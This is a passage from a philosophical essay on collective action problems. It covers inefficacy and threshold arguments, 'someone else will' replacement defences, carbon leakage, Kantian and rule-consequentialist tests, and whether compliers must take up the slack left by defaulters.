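Kagan shows that a purchase makes a difference only if the total number of buyers is a multiple of 25. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, the same as for 66 buyers, so nobody's purchase makes a difference, not even the 25th or the 50th. If 75 people buy chickens, every purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed away. Kagan accepts that someone who knew for certain that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken could buy one too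 without causing any harm.

People usually have some idea of the total, and Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this is enough to make the equality fail. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour as fuel. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning would give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts. But a buyer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that the total will not come near 18,000. If monthly sales vary around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about one in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain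 similar buffers, because there is waste and slack at every stage. The chance of making a difference depends much more on how far the total is likely to be from a tipping point than on how many people act.

Richard's shirts, however, fall apart after a month, so each month's count starts again from zero. If the leftover shirts lasted and he topped up his stock to 20,000 every month, each sale would cause him to print exactly one more shirt, however large his reserve. A buffer permanently absorbs a purchase only if the surplus disappears or producers ignore it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how particular industries work. Alastair Norcross, who made a calculation like Kagan's in 2004, maintains in a later reply that more complex supply chains do not undermine it. Richard Yetter Chappell adds, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), that real buffers would not create a conflict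 between the individual and the group, because if the people willing to change are too few to get past a buffer, they achieve nothing together either.

Carbon dioxide does accumulate, so a buffer cannot absorb it in this way. Budolfson objects instead that if one person abstains, others will push the atmosphere past any given threshold almost immediately. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, or about 1,200 tonnes a second, and a typical American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year. Giving up the car for a year would therefore postpone the crossing by about four thousandths of a second. Nefsky finds one exception. If global emissions peak and then decline, and the peak coincides with a threshold, a single drive could determine whether the world crosses it at all. She considers this possible but extremely unlikely.

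Postponement may be worth more than it seems. If crossing a threshold costs the world a trillion dollars in every later year, a delay of four thousandths of a second is worth about 120 dollars. But billions of people would share that gain, and none would notice it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover argued that harms spread this thinly still count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

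Budolfson accepts that such effects count for something, but denies that they simply add up. Suppose 10,000 men are about to be tortured by machines set at 9,999 units of current, and none of them could feel one more unit. You must either turn every dial up by one or have another man tortured at 9,999. If the effects simply added up, turning up the dials would be worse, because it would inflict 10,000 units of pain rather than 9,999, but you should obviously turn them up. Kagan doubts that a series of imperceptible steps can ever lead from no pain to agony. If the victim is asked after each step whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some step, and that step made a noticeable difference. If Kagan is right, these are threshold cases too, and the argument from expected value applies to them.

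Some writers avoid the question of thresholds by assigning each emitter a share of the total damage in proportion to their emissions. Gesang points out in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* that this is not an expected-utility analysis, because it ignores the probability of effects. Budolfson calls this kind of reasoning the average effects fallacy. In his example, hundreds of people leaving a stadium cross the road in front of an ambulance, and the patient dies. Suppose one person crosses with them, knowing that the crowd will not stop. This method assigns that person an average share of the death, even though the ambulance would have been just as late if they had waited.

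Even sound calculations of expected value may not lead to the conclusions people want. Nefsky compares Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and drives a large car for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, they have the same expected value. Judged by expected value alone, either Green's rare outing is wrong or each of Lavish's drives is acceptable. Nefsky concludes that expected value cannot fully explain what individuals owe.

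Nefsky herself proposes that an act can help without making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a supporter of Hillary Clinton who sees her vote as real progress towards a victory, although she doesn't expect it to decide the election. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) defends this attitude. It holds that an act is not superfluous if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to occur partly because too few people act in that way. James Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, objects that this account gives problematic results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act where they cannot make a difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. Even if Nefsky is right, her proposal is of little use to a lone herder on a doomed pasture, because nobody can help to bring about a recovery that is certain not to happen.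 It applies to schemes that might still succeed, where Johnson's third step is already doubtful.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Arms dealers, weapons scientists and AI developers often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, somebody else would do it. This claim about replacement differs from the herder's claim that his contribution is too small to matter. The arms dealer may admit that his shipment will kill people, and argue only that they would die anyway.

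The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian must tell George to accept. Williams thinks this verdict overlooks that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, and that George cannot treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.

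How much harm a refusal prevents depends on the chance *q* that someone else steps in, and on *f*, the harm the replacement would do as a fraction of the harm one would have done oneself. Refusing prevents a fraction 1 − *qf* of that harm. With a 90 per cent chance of an equally capable replacement, refusing prevents a tenth of the harm, and a tenth of a great harm can outweigh a salary. In George's case *f* is greater than 1, so his refusal makes matters worse if the replacement is certain. The defence that refusing would change nothing is strictly true only when *q* and *f* are both 1.

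People who use the argument usually estimate *q* and leave *f* at 1. But the next candidate is often less able, since employers tend to make their first offer to the person they rate highest. The replacement also leaves a post that someone else must fill, and if able chemists are scarce, some laboratory ends up with one chemist fewer. Recruiting also takes time, so a refusal may only delay the work. A six-month delay matters a great deal if a war or a treaty intervenes, but not at all if the weapon will sit in a warehouse for decades.

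The argument can also be circular. Suppose ten chemists could do the job, and each would refuse it if he thought the other nine would refuse too. Each can truthfully say that someone else would take it, but only because the others say the same. If they all agreed to refuse, the job would stay unfilled. The argument is stronger when at least one candidate would take the job whatever the others did, as in George's case.

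Some acts are wrong even when someone else would certainly have done them instead. Budolfson notes that nobody may steal a bicycle just because another thief would have taken it within the hour, since the theft still violates the owner's rights. In another of his cases, Ben wants to throw darts into Joe's body, so he pays a man who was about to do it not to, then throws the darts himself. Joe has no more wounds than he would have had otherwise, but Ben has still wronged him. Glover called one form of the refusal to do such acts the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may rule the world, but not through him. Glover was wary of it, because someone who follows it strictly may let others suffer to avoid doing wrong himself. The principle is easier to accept as a tie-breaker. If the same people will be harmed to the same extent either way, not wanting to be the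 one who harms them is a good enough reason to refuse.

### Leakage

In markets, replacement is usually partial. When a country burns less oil, the price falls and other buyers purchase more. The size of this leakage depends on how strongly other buyers and producers respond to the price. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in price leads other buyers to increase their purchases by *d* per cent and producers to reduce their output by *s* per cent. For a country too small to dominate the market, the share of its restraint that leaks away is *d*/(*d* + *s*). If *d* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.9, a quarter leaks. If producers pump the same amount at any price, *s* is zero and everything leaks. When a country leaves its own oil in the ground, the price rises and other producers pump more, so the share that leaks is *s*/(*d* + *s*). With the same figures that is three quarters, because other producers respond more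 strongly than buyers.

In *Global Environmental Problems*, Michael Hoel (1991) studied two countries whose governments respond directly to each other as they pollute a shared environment. Each country cuts its emissions until a further cut would cost it more than the damage it would avoid for itself. If one country cuts further out of concern for the world, each remaining tonne may do less damage, which would give the other country less reason to cut. Without an agreement, the other country's emissions rise by less than the first country's extra cut, so total emissions still fall.

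Hoel's more surprising result is that one country's promise to cut emissions can raise total emissions if countries later negotiate. The promise weakens that country's bargaining position, because the other side now loses less if the talks fail. Suppose that each unit of cuts is worth 1 to each country, and that cutting *a* units costs the first country 0.02*a*² and the second 0.005*a*². Without an agreement, the first cuts 25 units and the second cuts 100. Suppose also that in negotiations they settle on the cuts that maximise the product of their gains from agreeing, a common model of bargaining. They then cut about 65 and 163 units, or 228 in total. If the first country has already pledged to cut 45 units whatever happens, they instead cut about 71 and 154, or 225 in total. The total falls slightly because the pledge shifts cuts to the country where they cost more. If both countries had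 the same costs, such a pledge would reduce total emissions in this example.

Most estimates of leakage are modest. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined 25 modelling studies of climate policy and found that leakage typically lay between 5 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent. When the models included a charge on the carbon in imports, the mean fell to 6 per cent. Mustafa Babiker (2005), however, obtained rates of up to 130 per cent in a model in which energy-intensive industries relocate, so that restraint by rich countries increases global emissions. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence in trade data that the European Union's carbon market had driven manufacturing emissions abroad, although carbon prices were low at the time and many firms received free permits.

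A leakage rate of 14 per cent reduces the value of restraint by about a seventh. That could tip a close decision, but restraint would still be far from futile. A government that cites leakage as a reason not to act therefore has to show that its own case is closer to Babiker's model than to the average one. It should also explain why it cannot use a border charge to reduce leakage.

### Drivers, states and leading firms

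Johnson restricts his argument to users who are too small to damage the commons alone. This is easy to overlook when ministers and company directors borrow the argument. Suppose again that each new animal lowers the value of every animal on the pasture by 3/X, where X is the number of animals, here 1,000. A herder with one animal gains 1 by adding another and loses 0.003. A herder with 400 animals also gains 1 but loses 1.2, so he harms himself whatever the others do. Anyone who owns more than a third of the animals has a selfish reason to stop adding more, and can't claim that his choice makes no difference.

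Most states emit more than a driver, who emits a few tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and less than China, which emits about a third of the world's total. A country responsible for half a per cent of global emissions would delay any threshold by almost two days for each year in which it emitted nothing. That delay is far from decisive, but it is much longer than the four thousandths of a second that a driver could achieve.

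A large party can make its effect seem negligible by considering each of its acts separately. A ministry might say that one more power station will not change the climate, and then say the same about the next. Johnson discusses a poisoner who kills with many doses, each harmless on its own. The poisoner cannot use the herder's defence, because he controls every dose and therefore the total. A state that licenses power stations has similar control over its own emissions, though not over the world's.

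Size also changes the other arguments. If Budolfson is right about buffers, they may absorb a single shopper's choice, but a supermarket chain that stops selling a product will affect its producers. A leading firm may have no rival that could replace it immediately, so its restraint gains at least the time the next firm needs to catch up. Large parties also have less excuse for leaving the organising to others, since they can call a meeting and expect people to come. But they sometimes have more to lose. Johnson thinks we cannot expect companies to adopt costly protections voluntarily, because less scrupulous competitors may drive them out of business. If a firm's restraint only sends its customers to dirtier rivals, even a large firm may achieve nothing by stopping.

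### What futility excuses

Sometimes restraint is futile. In Budolfson's example, an asteroid will destroy the earth unless everyone travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it. If you know that far too few people will come, you need not spend your last days on the journey. Budolfson thinks this holds even if each person who comes delays the end by a thousandth of a second. The trip would take up most of the time you have left, and staying home violates nobody's rights.

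He generalises this into a principle. Someone who knows that most others will not cooperate, and that the result will be bad, need not cooperate if she also knows four things:

- Cooperating would require a significant sacrifice from her.
- There are no significant reasons for her to cooperate, based either on anyone's welfare or on rights and duties.
- Most of the others would not cooperate in her position either.
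- Cooperating would not make her part of a successful solution to some other collective problem.

Budolfson finds it hard to see how the principle could be false. This is mainly because its second condition assumes that there is no weighty reason to cooperate. The principle cannot settle whether a particular sacrifice is futile, since a party must establish the futility before applying the principle. It is still useful as a list of what a party must show, and the fact that nobody else is cooperating establishes only part of that list.

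Futility does not excuse theft or assault, which remain wrong even when someone else would have committed them, because the victims have rights. A person who cannot end poverty must still consider the one family that she could feed. Budolfson does not think that futility permits wasteful emissions, which one could avoid without much sacrifice, so it is unclear whether the view permits the Sunday drive in Sinnott-Armstrong's example. The permission to defect also lasts only until enough others begin to cooperate that restraint has some hope of success. A party that still refuses to contribute after that is free riding.

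Futility also does not excuse people from every way of contributing. In another of Budolfson's cases, you are caught in a stampede that is killing people, and anyone who stops running will be trampled. Everyone holds a button, and the stampede will end peacefully once more than half have pressed theirs. You may keep running, but you must press the button. The political equivalent of pressing the button is supporting a rule that would bind everybody. Johnson condemns only people and firms that actively oppose such rules. A company may be right that cleaning up alone would ruin it and leave the river just as dirty, but if it lobbies against a law that would make every company clean up, it helps cause the futility it uses as an excuse.

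## The view that you must act as everyone should, even alone

On the view that Johnson calls the standard answer, what a party owes does not depend on what other people do, so neither their refusal to contribute nor the futility of acting alone changes it. If every government ought to keep part of its fleet in port, then each one ought to, however many boats other countries send out. People appeal to this view when they ask "What if everyone did that?", and Kant is its best-known defender.

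### Kant's possible kingdom

In *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), better known as the *Groundwork*, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argues that a moral law must bind every rational being with absolute necessity. Its authority therefore cannot come from human nature or from the circumstances in which people live. The conduct of one's neighbours is one such circumstance. Kant does accept that people need experience to judge where a moral law applies.

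Kant states his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, in several ways. In one version, people must act only on a maxim that they could will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "when I need cash, I will borrow it on a false promise". In another version, each person must act as a lawmaking member of a kingdom of ends. *About the Groundwork* explains that Kant calls it a kingdom because its members regulate themselves by restricting the means they use.

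Kant's kingdom of ends does not exist, and he admits that someone who follows its laws cannot count on others to follow them too. But he writes that the law still holds "because it commands categorically", a line Korsgaard (1986) quotes in *The Right to Lie*.

Kant also holds that a good will keeps its full worth even if it accomplishes nothing. This claim concerns the worth of the will and does not settle which acts are duties, so it does not show that lone sacrifice is required. He adds that a good will is more than a wish, because it summons every means in its power. A government that truly willed the recovery of the cod would look for means that could work, and restraint that nobody matches may not be one of them.

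### Testing "I will defect when others do"

On Korsgaard's reading, an action fails the test of universal law if it would no longer achieve its purpose when everyone used it for that purpose. A false promise to repay a loan fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need of cash made them. The borrower relies on other people's honesty and makes an exception of himself.

A free rider in a working fishery fails Kant's test for the same reason. If every state took the fish that others spare, no state would be sparing any. But suppose a state's maxim is "when the others fish without limit, I will too, so as not to bear a loss that they refuse to share". If every state adopted this maxim, it would still protect each of them from that loss. The state also makes no exception for itself, since it does what the others are already doing. Kant's test therefore condemns free riding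 much more clearly than it condemns defecting after one's partners have defected.

Kant also asks whether one could will the world that would result if everyone adopted a maxim. If all five states adopted this one, they might all restrain themselves, and none would have occasion to fish freely. They might also all fish freely, each citing the other four. The maxim could leave the fish stock healthy or ruined, so it is unclear which world someone who wills it as a law is willing.

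The result also depends on how one describes the maxim:

- "I will restrain myself only if every other state does" allows a single cheat to end the scheme. A state that wants the stock to survive can hardly will that.
- "I will restrain myself unless my restraint would achieve nothing" seems to pass.
- "I will fish as much as I like whenever I can blame someone else" fails, because there is nearly always someone to blame.

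A government could send out the same boats under any of these maxims, so a minister can pick the description that suits him. A Kantian can answer that the test applies to the principle on which the government really acts. One way to identify that principle is to ask what the government would have done if the others had restrained themselves. If it would still have cheated, its decision did not depend on what the others did. This question can expose insincere excuses, but it does not help an honest government choose between two maxims that both pass the test.

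### Integrity in public and in private

Johnson's herder has a duty to campaign for an agreement but no duty to sell any cows before there is one. Marion Hourdequin objected in 2010 that a person of integrity cannot separate her politics from her private conduct in this way. Hedberg (2018) sets out Hourdequin's argument in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. People ought to work for a political solution to climate change and to live with integrity, which requires them to act in line with their commitments. They therefore ought to reduce their own emissions, unless they already do as much as one could reasonably expect. Hedberg compares a campaigner who emits carelessly with a plantation owner who calls for the abolition of slavery but keeps his slaves.

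The argument allows exceptions. A campaigner may fly around the country to give talks, and an activist who puts all her energy into politics may neglect her own emissions. Hedberg proposes that everyone else keep trying to do a little more than they do now, which is less than the standard answer demands. In his reply, *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson agreed with Hourdequin that people should make limited cuts, but denied that they must cut to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. If that level were 2 tonnes a year, someone who emits 15 tonnes might satisfy Johnson by cutting to 12, but the view that you must act as everyone should would require them to cut to 2.

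The demands of integrity also depend on efficacy more than they first appear to. To show that integrity is valuable, Hedberg cites Thomas Hill's example of an old woman in Nazi Germany who protests the laws against Jews, although people think her eccentric and she cannot expect to influence anyone. Her protest still seems admirable. But Hedberg concedes that integrity would not require private cuts if they did nothing to help the cause. Similarly, someone who does not believe in God does not betray her commitment to the climate by failing to pray for it.

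These two examples suggest different conclusions. The woman's protest expresses a judgment about the laws whether or not anybody listens. A quiet cut in emissions is more like the prayer, because someone who sincerely thinks it useless can skip it without hypocrisy. Hedberg replies that private cuts help by making campaigners more persuasive, as Johnson had already suggested. That is a good reason for a public figure to cut back, but it applies less to someone whose habits nobody sees. Integrity also gives little reason for restraint to a government that never supported catch limits, because it can fish freely without contradicting itself.

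Hourdequin's other objection is to the commons model itself, in which each herder weighs only his own gains and losses. Hourdequin draws on a Confucian idea that people's relations to others are part of who they are. A herder is also a neighbour and perhaps a cousin, so what is rational for him and what is rational for the village need not conflict as sharply as the model assumes. This is plausible for twenty families who share a pasture, but less so for rival fishing states. Close relations can also make a refusal more hurtful and give a person more reason to refuse in return. In a later reply, *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), Hourdequin argues that unilateral cuts can communicate something to others and make the collective problem easier to solve. Because this argument relies on the effects of the cuts, it would not support a duty to act alone where nobody responds.

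### Lone pacifists

Rules that would be best if everyone followed them can be disastrous when some people do not. If every state renounced force, there would be no wars. But a state that disarms alone among aggressive neighbours may lose its independence, and its weakness may tempt them to attack. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection, the charge that a theory tells people to act as though they lived in an ideal world.

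Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain the logic with an example from David Estlund. Pill A cures your pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B removes the nausea. Taking both is best, but if pill B is unavailable, taking neither is better than taking pill A alone. In the same way, one party's doing its share of an ideal scheme may do harm if the others don't do theirs.

This objection applies where a party's contribution does no good without the others' contributions, or where restraint exposes the party to attack. It does not apply in the basic fishery, where one state's restraint adds 2 units to the group's total whatever the others do. Restraint can even do more good when others refuse. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, reports John Broome's argument that this is true of cutting emissions, because each further tonne does more damage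 than the one before. If damage rose with the square of total emissions, reducing the total from 100 units to 99 would avoid 199 units of damage, while reducing it from 50 to 49 would avoid only 99.

Korsgaard takes the objection seriously and answers it through Kant's most notorious example. A murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside, and Kant says that one may not lie to him. Korsgaard argues that Kant's own formulas disagree about this. The murderer must assume that you do not know what he plans, so a lie would deceive him even if everyone lied to murderers. The maxim therefore passes the test of universal law. But another of Kant's formulas forbids treating humanity merely as a means, and it rules out every lie, because nobody can assent to a deception without knowing about it, and then it no longer deceives. (Alexander Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*,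 disputes the first half of this and argues that the universal law formula commits Kant to the ban as well.)

Korsgaard uses the disagreement between the formulas to build a two-level theory. In ordinary life, people should live up to the kingdom of ends. In evil circumstances, where doing so would make them tools of evil, the kingdom of ends becomes a goal to work towards, and special rules govern how they may resist. The universal law formula applies at both levels, so nobody may do what others in the same circumstances could not also do. Korsgaard finds a precedent in Kant's writings on war. Kant thought the highest political good required peace, but instead of asking nations to be pacifists, he proposed laws of war that would keep peace possible.

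Korsgaard objects to the seemingly simpler view that people may break a rule when following it would have very bad consequences. She argues that this view does not specify how bad the consequences must be, and that if very bad ones justify a breach, it is hard to see why slightly bad ones do not. On her theory, the ideal helps people decide when a departure is justified and which departure is least objectionable. It also explains why someone may reasonably regret a lie that she was right to tell. Kugelberg and Stemplowska doubt that this guidance requires a picture of full compliance, since a theory can identify the values at stake without one.

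Her exception fits some defaulters better than others. A state that overfishes openly is not much like the murderer, because it is neither deceiving nor coercing anyone. A state that signs a treaty and then secretly sends out boats is closer to him, because it exploits the honesty of the other parties. Even then, cheating in return may not be the best response. In another of Korsgaard's cases, a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who deserve his money. Someone who sees through the pretence could lie to him to get the money. Korsgaard cannot show that this lie is forbidden, but she thinks it is better to tell the philanthropist that one knows what he is doing. By analogy, a government that catches a treaty partner cheating should confront it before sending out boats of its own.

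Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), looks for an answer in the content of the maxims. There would be no violence if everyone acted on "never use violence", but the same is true of "never use violence except in necessary defence against an aggressor", because there would be no aggressors. Kant's test therefore does not require anyone to be a lone pacifist.

This also lets in terrible maxims. If everyone followed "never use violence unless someone else has, and then kill as many people as you can", there would again be no violence. The second half of the maxim would never take effect, so it could permit anything and still pass a test that considers only universal compliance. Parfit therefore proposes asking whether one could rationally will that any number of people follow the maxim, not just everyone. This rules out the murderous maxim, which would be catastrophic as soon as one person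 used violence. A Kantian must then consider partial compliance when choosing a maxim, even if the chosen maxim binds everyone.

### Rules that only some people accept

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. They face the ideal-world objection too, because a code that everyone accepted and obeyed would need no rules for punishing thieves or repelling invaders.

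Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), compares codes on the assumption that about 90 per cent of people in each new generation accept them. Because of the remaining 10 per cent, a code needs rules for dealing with people who reject morality. Hooker admits that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Michael Ridge, in *Introducing Variable-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2006), objects that the code that is best at 90 per cent might not be best at another rate. Ridge would calculate the expected value of each code at every rate of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent, and choose the code with the highest average.

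Suppose a hundred farmers each own a farm on a flood plain. Under one possible rule, each farmer must help build a shared levee, at a cost of 2 units. If at least 70 farmers help, the levee holds and saves every farmer 10 units, but otherwise it fails completely. Under the alternative rule, each farmer must raise their own house on a mound, which costs 3 units and saves that farmer 6. Farmers who do not accept the rule do nothing.

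| Farms that accept the rule | Total gain if the rule is "build the levee" | Total gain if the rule is "raise a mound" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 300 |
| 90 | 820 | 270 |
| 70 | 860 | 210 |
| 60 | −120 | 180 |
| 30 | −60 | 90 |
| Average over all rates, 0 to 100 | 207 | 150 |

Hooker's test and Ridge's both select the levee. If 60 farms accept it, they spend 120 units on a levee that the river washes away, when mounds would have gained them 180. Hooker can avoid this because his code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, which can override the others. The farmers would then have to decide whether losing their houses counts as a disaster, and that brings back the question of how bad the consequences must be, which Korsgaard hoped to avoid.

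Ridge's average goes wrong here because the levee does so well at rates between 70 and 100 per cent. If only 60 farms will accept the rule, no single farmer can bring about any of those rates. In *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (2018), Abelard Podgorski argues that the trouble with ideal worlds is one case of a more general problem with distant worlds, which affects any theory that bases what someone ought to do on worlds that differ from ours in ways that are not up to that person. Considering more rates does not solve the problem, since most of them are also far from the actual one. Even the actual rate may not be enough, because it matters *which* 60 farms accept the rule if some farms lie at the bend where the river usually breaks through.

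A theory that avoids distant worlds has to hold everything fixed except the agent's own choice, which makes it hard to distinguish from act consequentialism, on which each person should do whatever has the best results given what others will do. On that theory, a farmer must find out how many of his neighbours will contribute before he can know his duty. Rule consequentialists can reply that morality is a code that people teach their children and rely on one another to keep, so it has to be simpler and more stable than a fresh calculation for every flood. This is a reason to accept some bad results from a good code, but it is less persuasive when everyone knows that the levee will fail.

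### "Contribute unless too few others do"

An obvious remedy is to write the condition into the rule, as in "help build the levee if at least 69 others will, and otherwise raise a mound". If each farm knows what the others will do, and they build whenever enough of them accept the rule, it does as well as the better of the two simple rules at every rate of acceptance. Its average is about 326, far above that of either simple rule. A more complicated rule is harder to teach and gives evasive people more to argue about, but in this example it could lose much of its value and still be better than either simple rule.

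This condition resembles reciprocity but has a different basis. A reciprocator stops contributing because others have not contributed, while the conditional rule lets a farm stop because the levee would fail. These reasons can lead to different conclusions in the case of the workshops on the river, where even a lone settling tank adds 4 units to the workshops' total, although its owner loses 5.5. Reciprocity would allow the owner not to install the tank if the others had not installed theirs. A rule chosen only for its direct effects on the total would require the owner to install it, and the benefit to the village downstream would strengthen the case.

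"Too few" can therefore mean too few for the scheme to work, or too few for the contributor to break even. The first meaning restates the view that nobody owes a futile sacrifice, and the second reintroduces reciprocity. A rule consequentialist might adopt the second for its effects, if workshops that could not rely on a neighbour's tank were more likely to install their own. The condition would lapse if it did not lead to more tanks. Some rules should have no such condition. The rule against killing prisoners, for example, binds an army even when the enemy breaks it.

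The conditional rule also has a weakness that the simple levee rule lacks. Suppose that all hundred farms accept the conditional rule, but each expects the others to raise mounds. Each then follows the rule by raising a mound, and together they gain 300 units when they could have had 800. Nobody has broken the rule, and no farm could have done better by building alone. Farms that accept the simple levee rule build regardless of what the others expect, so if at least 70 accept it, they get their levee.

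## Whether compliers owe only their fair share or must do more

When some parties refuse to contribute, the willing ones can also seem to owe more. If half the farms on a flood plain refuse to work on the levee, the rest may still be able to finish it by working twice as long. Philosophers call this taking up the slack, which means doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs.

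Much of the debate concerns a case that goes back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore. Any one of the adults could rescue all the children, but under a fair division each would rescue one. Nine of the adults walk away. The tenth cannot plead futility, because every rescue saves a life whatever the others do. Philosophers disagree about how much she now owes:

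- The default makes no difference. She must rescue as many children as she can at a reasonable cost, just as she would if a fallen tree had kept the other nine from the water.
- She owes one rescue, because that is all she would have owed if everyone had complied.
- She must take up at least some of the slack, but the nine who left it have wronged her as well as the children.

### Missing rescuers and fallen trees

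In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Singer argued that affluent people should give to famine relief until giving more would make them worse off than the people they help. A weaker version of his principle lets them stop before sacrificing anything morally important. One objection is that if everybody gave, nobody would have to give much, perhaps £5 each. Singer replies that by giving more than £5 he will prevent more suffering (quoted in Finley, *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, 2023).

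A consequentialist treats the nine absent adults like any other fact about the situation, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain. Their absence can change what the tenth should do, because ten rescues may exhaust one swimmer when one rescue each would have tired nobody, but an obstacle such as a fallen tree would have changed it in the same way. Deontologists, who deny that outcomes alone decide what is right, can also treat the absence like any other fact. They would let her stop if the next rescue seriously endangered her life, but until then they need not care why nobody else is helping.

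### Murphy's limit on sacrifice

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that affluent people need not cover for others who fail to help the starving. He worried partly that if conscientious people must make up for defaulters, someone who would rather keep his money will be tempted to rely on "those with tenderer consciences than himself". Finley replies that even if a defaulter predicts that others will step in, they can still demand his contribution, so he is just as much at fault. This answers the moral worry, though Finley accepts that the temptation may remain.

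Liam Murphy gave the view its most developed form in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He holds that the duty to help people in need belongs jointly to everyone who can help, whereas each individual has a separate duty not to harm. Each person therefore owes only a fair share of the help the group owes. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, sets out the collective principle of beneficence that Murphy builds on this idea. Everyone must do as much good as possible, but nobody has to sacrifice so much that their expected well-being falls below what it would be if everyone complied.

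Let *W* be a person's expected well-being if she does nothing, given what others are doing, and let *F* be her expected well-being if everyone complied. Murphy's principle can require her to give up at most *W* − *F*, or nothing if *F* is higher than *W*. Suppose that rescuing one child would lower the tenth adult's well-being by 1 unit, so that *W* is 0 and *F* is −1. She then has to give up at most 1 unit, which is enough for one rescue. The limit applies to her sacrifice, not to the number of children she saves, so if she could save all ten by throwing them a rope and lose only 1 unit, she would have to throw it.

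Murphy designed the formula for beneficence, where the benefits go to others, and it works less well for schemes that repay their contributors. In the basic fishery, each state gains 2 if all five restrain themselves. If the other four keep fishing, the fifth gets 0 by fishing too. *F* is then already higher than *W*, so the formula, read literally, requires no restraint. Applying fair shares to a fishery requires defining a share as a contribution, such as ten boats kept in port, rather than as a level of well-being.

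### Miller's responsible agents

David Miller applies the idea to schemes of this kind in *Taking up the slack?* (2013). One of his examples is an agreement that gives each country a quota of ocean fish, set so that stocks will last if every country keeps to its quota. He assumes that all parties know their fair shares and that those who default could have complied.

Miller objects to treating non-compliers like a fallen tree that keeps people from reaching children, because adults who walk away, unlike the tree, are responsible for the children they abandon. He concludes that it would be wrong to require someone who has done her part to make up for their failure. She may have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but justice does not require it, and nobody may force her.

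One can accept that the nine are responsible without accepting this conclusion. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that people do not usually think a wrongdoer's responsibility excuses everyone else from helping the victim. In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska (2019) gives the example that strangers can have a duty to help orphans whose parents were murdered, just as they can when the parents died naturally. If a murder can create duties for innocent people, it is hard to see why nine desertions cannot.

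Anja Karnein, who defended a duty to take up the slack in 2014, agrees with Miller that responsibility stays with the defaulters and that it is unfair for a complier to have to do their work. But what the tenth adult owes the children is separate from her grievance against the nine who left, because the children did nothing to cause it.

### When the shares are fixed

Stemplowska raises two objections to the idea that a party's share stays fixed after the first division. One concerns its timing. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05, another twenty seconds later, and so on, any moment chosen for dividing the rescues would be arbitrary. A natural solution is to divide the rescues again whenever somebody leaves, so that if five adults go, the other five owe two rescues each, and if nine go, the last owes ten. Murphy rejects this. He could instead choose a time before anyone had defaulted,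 but some problems have no such time. As David Owen remarks, refugees exist only because some governments have already failed in their duties.

The other objection, which Stemplowska credits to Victor Tadros, is that shares must be able to shrink. Suppose one adult saves all ten children with no detectable loss to herself. If what each person owes does not depend on what others do, the other nine adults still owe a rescue each, although no child is left in the water. They cannot owe her compensation instead, since she has lost nothing, and in any case their duty was to the children. If their duty lapses because there is nothing left to do, what people owe does depend on what others have done, and it is hard to see why shares may shrink for this reason but never grow.

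This second objection is strong against a share defined as a task, such as one child per adult, but weaker against Murphy's formula, which fixes only the most that a person must sacrifice. Once every child is safe, that limit is unchanged, but there is no more good to do within it. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), a partial defence of Murphy, argues that three common objections to fair shares fail against his account. It holds that fair shares can ground duties to third parties as extensive as a duty to take up the slack, or more extensive. The rope case suggests one way this could happen. Fair shares can also be large. If ending severe poverty took a tenth of every rich person's income, someone who now gives a hundredth could not cite Murphy as a reason to give no more.

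According to the same defence, advocates of taking up the slack tend not to explain where a complier's duties end. "Reasonable cost" is a vague limit, especially for a government that faces one crisis after another.

### Emergencies

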